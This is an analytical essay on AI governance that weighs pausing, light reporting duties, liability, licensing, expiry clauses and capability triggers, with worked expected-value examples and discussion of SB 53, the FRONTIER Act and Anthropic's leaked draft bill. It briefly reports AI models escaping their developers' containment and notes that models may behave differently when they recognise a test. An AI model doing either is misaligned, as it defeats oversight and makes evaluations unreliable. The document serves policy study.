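Gan's scenario, by contrast, seems to favour an immediate pause. Pausing for a year at the start and using the freed computing power for safety cuts the risk from 75% to 15%, and no later start does better. Waiting helps appreciably only if stronger models make safety research more productive and much of the earlier knowledge becomes outdated. If productivity triples and half the earlier knowledge becomes outdated, the best time to pause is after about nine months, but this lowers the risk by only about 3 percentage points more than an immediate pause.

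The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Gan counts time from the point when AI can already automate software engineering. Members of the AI Futures Project have median estimates for that point between 2027 and 2030. They agree that aggressive pacing would be good from roughly then on, but disagree about whether it would be good today.

### Time that buys protection

In the wild-land example, the planner learned by waiting whether the land was valuable, but waiting did not make development less harmful. Safety research can both reveal whether an AI system is dangerous and make it safer.

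Suppose a system would bring a benefit of 150 but has a 10% chance of causing a loss of 1,000. Launching now has an expected value of 150 − 100 = 50. Waiting a year reduces the benefit to 140, and the value of waiting depends on what happens in that year.

| During the year | Value of waiting |
|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 40 |
| Research halves the danger | 90 |
| A perfect test shows whether the system is dangerous | 126 |
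| Research halves the danger, then the test | 133 |

Only the test creates quasi-option value, because it lets the developer cancel the launch after bad news. Research that halves the danger makes waiting worthwhile even if nobody learns anything about the particular system. The two benefits overlap, so the research adds 50 when there is no test but only 7 when there is a perfect one. The less a developer can trust its tests, the more the benefit of a delay has to come from reducing the danger.

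In Gan's model, all the benefit of a pause comes from protection. His regulator commits to a plan in advance and never revises it, so the quasi-option value is zero. One of Bostrom's models includes both protection and learning. Safety work gradually reduces the danger, and the developer runs a test every time the risk has fallen by another fifth. A system with a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe fails the test 30% of the time. Such tests quickly expose a very dangerous system but barely distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. The best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing.

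Information would also help a regulator in Gan's position, but information about safety research would help more than information about the danger. If evidence raised the lowest plausible productivity of safety research from 69% to 100% of the assumed level, keeping both promises would reduce five-year services by 4.1% instead of 13%. Developers could start collecting that evidence now by measuring how much their methods reduce dangerous behaviour and whether those methods still work on the next, stronger model.

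## Legal duties that keep both options open

A duty to measure and report how well safety methods work would be useful whether a government later tightened its rules or dropped them, so people who disagree about the size of the danger might still agree on some duties. To find such duties, we can ask how much we would learn from each one, how much of the harm it would keep preventable, and how much of its cost society would recover if the legislature repealed it.

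All three affect the earlier comparison of acting and waiting. In that example, a duty with a sunk cost of 40 would prevent a loss of 150, the danger was real with probability 0.3, and acting now was worth 5. Suppose that a government that waits could still avert 60% of the loss, but has only a 30% chance of getting a warning and acting on it in time. Waiting is then worth 0.3 × 0.3 × (0.6 × 150 − 40) = 4.5, slightly less than acting now. Now suppose that some light duties, costing 1 in total, would raise the chance of a timely response to 60% and the avertable share to 80%. Adopting them and holding back the expensive duty would be worth

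0.3 × 0.6 × (0.8 × 150 − 40) − 1 = 13.4.

This is much better than either of the original plans, and would still beat acting now even if the light duties cost 9. The hard part is showing that an actual law would improve the response this much. The table gives rough judgments for nine kinds of duty or clause.

| Duty or clause | What it teaches | How it keeps harm avertable | What society recovers on repeal |
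|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting and transparency | Much about risks the company knows of | Earlier warning | Nearly everything |
| Whistleblower protection | What a company would rather not report | Earlier warning | Nearly everything |
| Outside evaluation | Much, if the tests are sound | Earlier warning | Most of the cost |
| Weight security | Little | Prevents theft, so the developer can still withdraw the model | Running costs, but not construction |
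| Conditional rule | Little until it takes effect | Fast response, if the trigger comes early | Nearly everything, if the trigger never comes |
| Expiry clause | Whatever the review before renewal finds | Not at all, and the duty may lapse too soon | Future costs, without a vote to repeal |
| Liability | Some, through lawsuits and insurance | Deterrence only | Most of the cost |
| Licensing | Whatever applicants have to show | Can stop an irreversible step | Running costs, but not lost time |
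| Moratorium | Little, unless research continues | Stops the riskiest steps while it lasts | Very little, because lost time is gone |

### Preparing to regulate

Winter and Bullock built a whole strategy around duties like those in the first rows. In *Radical Optionality*, their essay of April 2026, they advise governments to avoid heavy regulation for now and prepare to regulate well later. They make four assumptions:

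- Transformative AI, which would change society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, may arrive within ten years.
- Nobody knows what it will be able to do, what benefits and risks it will bring, or how best to govern it.
- A technology with such large military uses will inevitably need some government oversight.
- Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight, so they cannot wait until the technology exists.

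The fourth assumption is that failing to prepare is much harder to reverse than preparing. A government that waits a year can still spend the money it saved, but it cannot recover the year of experience it missed. If it hires AI experts and turns out not to need them, it can give them other work.

Winter and Bullock want companies to publish information about their safety practices and report the more sensitive details to a federal agency, with independent audits to follow. They would protect whistleblowers, set security standards for model weights, and assure companies that sharing safety information doesn't break antitrust law. They would establish the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, in law and give it more money. They also want governments to hire more experts than they currently need, perhaps with a reserve corps from industry for emergencies.

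The order of legal duties also matters. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a federal framework proposed by OpenAI and concludes that its obligations form a sequence with unstated prerequisites. A law can require audits immediately, but they will reveal little until there are competent auditors.

Winter and Bullock claim that these measures would place only negligible burdens on companies and innovation, and that taxpayers would bear the cost. They have some evidence that the burden of reporting is small, since none of the affected AI companies objected to the basic idea of the Biden administration's proposed reporting rule, though OpenAI and Anthropic suggested changes. They concede that audits cost more, and badly drafted whistleblower protection could make it easier for employees to take trade secrets.

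They go further and say that governments should spend an almost unlimited amount on preparation, because even a 5% chance of some positive effect would justify the cost. Whether it would depends on the size of the effect. A measure that costs $10 billion and has a 5% chance of working must be worth at least $200 billion if it works. Preventing a catastrophe would easily be worth that, but a slightly better-informed agency might not be. The budgets under discussion are far smaller, though. Roll Call reports that a House draft from June would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI. At that price, even a very small improvement would be worthwhile.

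Critics who find the strategy too weak want strict rules now, such as a licensing system that requires proof of safety. Winter and Bullock reply that the most sweeping proposals, such as a treaty banning frontier development, have no realistic chance of becoming law soon. They argue that supporters should therefore back preparation while they continue to campaign. Bullock (2026) adds that preparation is better than the status quo even by these critics' standards. This argument is convincing unless a light law uses up the political will for a stronger one.

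The essay's proposal has a more basic difficulty. It proposes that governments step in when it becomes clear that regulation is necessary, but if warning comes late or not at all, that may not become clear in time. So the strategy also needs a rule for when to stop preparing and act, which the essay does not supply.

Other critics fear that a government with new powers will use them too soon. Winter and Bullock accept that this could happen, and call for close oversight by elected officials. They point out that most of their measures give agencies information and staff, not the power to stop anything. An unprepared government might also overreact in an emergency. They left out broader emergency powers because a government could abuse them, and cite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which officials appeared to punish the company for a lawful position in a contract negotiation. Without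 those powers, however, a government could detect a danger early and still have no lawful way to stop it.

### What California, New York and the EU require

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, for example, impose light duties. Both require the largest frontier developers to publish a document explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. SB 53 also requires developers to publish reports on new models, report serious safety incidents and protect some whistleblowers. A company that breaks its own published commitments can be fined. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the RAISE Act was due to follow in January 2027.

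Anthropic endorsed SB 53 partly because it would formalise what the company and many of its competitors already did. SB 53 was typical of the state bills that passed. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of state and international rules, finds that modest bills mirroring industry practice became law and the most demanding ones failed. A law that copies existing practice imposes little burden, but it also produces less new information than its length suggests, because companies were already publishing much of what it requires. Its main benefit is that it prevents companies under competitive pressure from quietly abandoning the practice.

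The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for more detail. A developer that follows it has to write a safety and security framework and a separate report on how each model complies with that framework, and sometimes has to send these to a regulator, the European AI Office. The code is voluntary, but it describes how to comply with the AI Act, which is binding. Under that act, the European Commission was due to gain the power in August 2026 to fine developers of general-purpose models.

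Winter and Bullock see publication and confidential reporting as complements. Outside researchers can check what a company publishes, while a regulator can receive details that would help competitors or criminals if they were public. American states generally lack the secure facilities and staff to use such details, so a federal agency would have to collect them. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models before wide release. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that more than two dozen AI safety advocates call for the release of the framework's details, which the government had shared only in outline with a few companies. Officials can learn from a secret review, but nobody else can judge how much they have learned.

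Whistleblowers could reveal what the official reports leave out. SB 53's new protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address catastrophic risks, so it might not help an engineer who discovered a problem by accident. California's general law protects any employee who reports a violation of the law, but a model may be dangerous without anyone having broken the law. Winter and Bullock give the example of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. Releasing a model like that without warning would probably have been legal. Winter and Bullock support a bill in Congress that would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger even if it involves no violation.

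### Overriding state law and setting expiry dates

Congress has repeatedly considered overriding these state laws. A 2025 proposal would have stopped states from enforcing almost any AI law for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft bill combining an override with federal duties, which they introduced in July as the FRONTIER Act. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026), Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the draft turns the current floor on state legislation into a federal ceiling. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls it the best federal framework yet proposed, but thinks that as written, its sweeping override would make it do more harm than good. In late October the House bill was still pending and senators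 were still negotiating their own, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

A federal override of state AI laws is hard to reverse. Only 27 bills became law in 2023, so Winter and Bullock expect that Congress would rarely repeal an override or follow it with new federal rules. They want Congress to settle on a federal approach to each problem first and then override only the state laws that conflict with it. This applies the planner's reasoning from the wild-land example to deregulation.

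The June draft also contained expiry dates. Its main duties, including twice-yearly audits by licensed outside organisations, would end after three years, as would CAISI's authority, according to DLA Piper's *US Federal*. An expiry date makes society more likely to recover from a mistaken rule, because nobody has to win a vote to repeal it. But a rule that addresses a real danger also lapses if Congress fails to renew it.

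In the earlier example, 30 of the duty's cost of 40 was recoverable. Suppose that nobody would ever repeal the duty if it had no expiry date, and that the whole loss of 150 would come after that date. If the danger proves false, which has a probability of 0.7, expiry saves 30, for an expected saving of 21. If the danger is real and Congress doesn't renew the duty, society loses 150 but saves 30, a net loss of 120. Expiry is therefore worthwhile only if Congress would renew a needed duty at least 42% of the time.

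Expiry dates suit costly restrictions better than they suit reporting duties or efforts to build expertise. If a testing centre needs years to become competent, a three-year limit could end its authority just as it becomes useful. Expiry also saves little money when a duty is inexpensive to comply with.

### Security, liability and permission

Securing model weights fails the test of recoverable cost, because a developer cannot get back what it spends on secure buildings and hardware, but it may still be worth requiring. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and stolen copies of a dangerous model would do harm valued at 1,000. Security that costs 5 breaks even if it lowers the chance of theft by 5 percentage points, even if society recovers none of the cost. Winter and Bullock prefer voluntary standards, with compliance as a condition of federal contracts, but that would leave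 out developers that don't want such contracts.

Liability makes a developer pay for harm afterwards, so a legislature can adopt it without predicting which models will be dangerous. Bullock mentions a proposal by the legal scholar Gabriel Weil that combines compulsory insurance, punitive damages and strict liability, under which a victim need not prove carelessness. An insurer would have a reason to inspect the developer, which could reveal new information. But a company worth $100 billion that causes $1 trillion of harm can pay at most a tenth of it, and after extinction no lawsuit would be possible. Liability therefore works best for moderate harms that people survive.

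Requiring a licence can prevent harm that liability could only punish. It also makes the developer, which knows most about its model, produce the evidence. The main drawback is delay, because the lost time can't be recovered when the law ends. Requiring a licence only for the release of weights would let regulators block an irreversible step while people continued to learn from a hosted version. Requiring one for training would also cover the dangers of internal use, but a refusal would prevent researchers from studying that model.

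A moratorium gives up more time and produces no information itself, so it is worth considering only when people have a good use for the delay.

Conditional rules are meant to avoid imposing restrictions too early. The legislature writes the restriction now, but it takes effect only if a specified trigger occurs, and the difficulty is choosing that trigger. The restriction places almost no burden on society unless the trigger occurs, and then the legislature doesn't have to pass a new law. Winter and Bullock recommend such "if-then" rules and would let agencies update the definitions, which SB 1047 did not allow for its dollar threshold.

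### Proving that a catastrophe is imminent

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to make its case to a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

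The procedure has several slow steps. Evaluators would examine developers periodically and have 72 hours to report an imminent risk, but the 72 hours would start only after they finished their assessment. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that Commerce would then have to build a detailed case separate from the evaluators' findings, and that the court would decide every question without deferring to Commerce or the evaluators. The court would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, noted that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of not blocking it.

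The summer's incidents may not have met this test. LawAI, the institute where Winter and Bullock work, counted OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AISI among the organisations that had announced serious containment failures by late August. None of the reported incidents appears to have caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. The government could have cited them as signs of worse harm to come, but it would have had to prove that this harm was imminent. Before the Hugging Face break-in, the government would have had even less evidence to show a court, because OpenAI itself believed that its test environment was highly isolated.

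The required level of proof matters as much as the speed. The earlier test catches 80% of dangerous models, and one flag from it raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to 31%. If a judge required proof that the model was more likely than not to be dangerous, Commerce would lose. A second, independent flag would raise the chance to 64%, but only 64% of dangerous models would fail both tests. If blocking the model for a year costs 10 and would prevent a loss of 1,000 when the model is dangerous, blocking is worthwhile whenever the chance of danger is above 1%. A court that required more than 50% would allow many models that the government should block.

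Imminence is also the wrong test for some irreversible steps. Suppose a developer plans to release a model's weights tomorrow, and a criminal group would need a year to turn the model into a weapon. The harm is a year away, so a court might not call it imminent. But today is the last day to prevent the release. A better test would be whether the next step would make a serious harm much harder to prevent.

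Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the draft in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He said that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse, but that the conditions for using it must not be so strict that nobody can. The draft would leave the government's export controls and national security powers in place. Cimino said it was probably time to reconsider the damage thresholds, which came from California law, and promised to revise the wording on state laws. On December 7, Amodei said he had not read the text and acknowledged mistakes, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*.

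The fear of abuse has a basis. Over the summer, sweeping export controls shut down two of Anthropic's most advanced models after what Politico called "a whirlwind series of phone calls" between officials and executives. So the government can already act within days, but it can do so without a clear standard or a prompt hearing. Mowshowitz wants a formal power to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards.

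A short automatic hold would be one way to keep both options open. If a hosted model brings a benefit of 10 units a year, stopping it for two weeks loses about 0.4 units. The hold is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a 1,000-unit loss by more than 0.04 percentage points. To limit abuse, the hold could end after two weeks unless a judge extended it, and the law could bar officials from imposing another without new evidence. A model that many hospitals depended on would need an exception or a backup, because even a short interruption could be dangerous.

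### Measuring capability instead of danger

A trigger based on what a model can do can come earlier than one that requires proof that the model will cause harm. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed evolving limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. Downes (2026), in a short commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That criticism is too harsh if someone enforces the safeguard condition, but fair if each company decides for itself when it has met it.

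The suggested measure is perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts the next fragment of a text. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments. Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and a lower loss means better prediction. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and its models began to solve open mathematical problems when the loss fell to about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to about 2.1.

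A developer can calculate this measure after the first stage of training, before staff start using the model, so a trigger based on it could cover the period of internal use that release-based laws miss. The measure also depends less on how a model behaves when it recognises a test. But it does not directly show whether the model is dangerous.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on December 4 that the companies' figures are not comparable, because each company measures its loss on its own private code. If so, a developer could game a limit on loss by choosing code that is harder to predict. It could also stay within the limit while improving the model through reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards successful outputs. By Kaplan's figures, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, about 0.904, so a limit on loss alone would have treated them as equals,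 even though they scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability.

Kaplan also warned that such a limit would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". If he is right, the trigger would increase the danger as well as fail to detect it. An outside body could fix the comparability problem by running every model on the same secret test, but the test would still miss what a model learns later.

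One answer is to use several triggers, any one of which is enough. Suppose a regulator has two independent tests like the one above. If a flag from either counts, the rule catches 96% of dangerous models instead of 80%, but it also flags 36% of safe ones instead of 20%. This would be a reasonable way to choose which models get two more weeks of evaluation, since a false alarm would delay a safe model only briefly, but it would be a poor reason to ban a model. The regulator could then use a stricter test to decide whether a longer restriction applied.

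### Who would use the power

A conditional rule still needs someone to decide that its condition has been met. More reports and experts would not help if nobody acted on their findings. In the example at the start of this section, the light duties raised the chance of a timely response to 60%. If that chance were below 25%, the government would do better to impose the expensive duty at once.

Everyone who might make the decision has some reason to hold back. OpenAI's proposal names no outside verifier or government overseer, so the companies would judge their own compliance. Companies do sometimes accept a real competitive disadvantage, as Altman and Brockman say OpenAI did in September when it paused the training and evaluation of its top models. But a company that believes a rival is close behind has a strong reason to decide that its safeguards are good enough. Kaplan's reply suggests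 evaluators who work inside the companies, which would provide better information but would not give anyone outside the power to stop a model.

Evaluators have their own conflict of interest. Anthropic's draft would let developers pay them, if the payment did not depend on the results, and would let evaluators certify themselves. Hashim quotes Bullock's warning that auditors would then compete to offer the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. Licensing evaluators, as in the FRONTIER Act, and having a public body assign them to developers would both help.

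An official who can block a model may find it easiest to wait. Blocking a model that turns out to be harmless is a visible mistake, and an official who prevents a catastrophe may never be able to prove it. Waiting another week for better evidence usually seems low-risk, and the official may not recognise the last week when it is safe to wait. Elected politicians face the same pressures and take longer to act.

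A legislature can reduce these problems by deciding in advance what happens if nobody acts. If a model passes an agreed capability threshold, the law could forbid its internal use until an evaluator has confirmed that specified safeguards work. Delay by officials would no longer let the developer go ahead, and an official who wanted to allow the model's use sooner would have to say so publicly and give reasons. Under Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit, the developer must similarly stop at the cap until the regulator raises it. The law would still depend on honest measurements, and a later government could repeal it.
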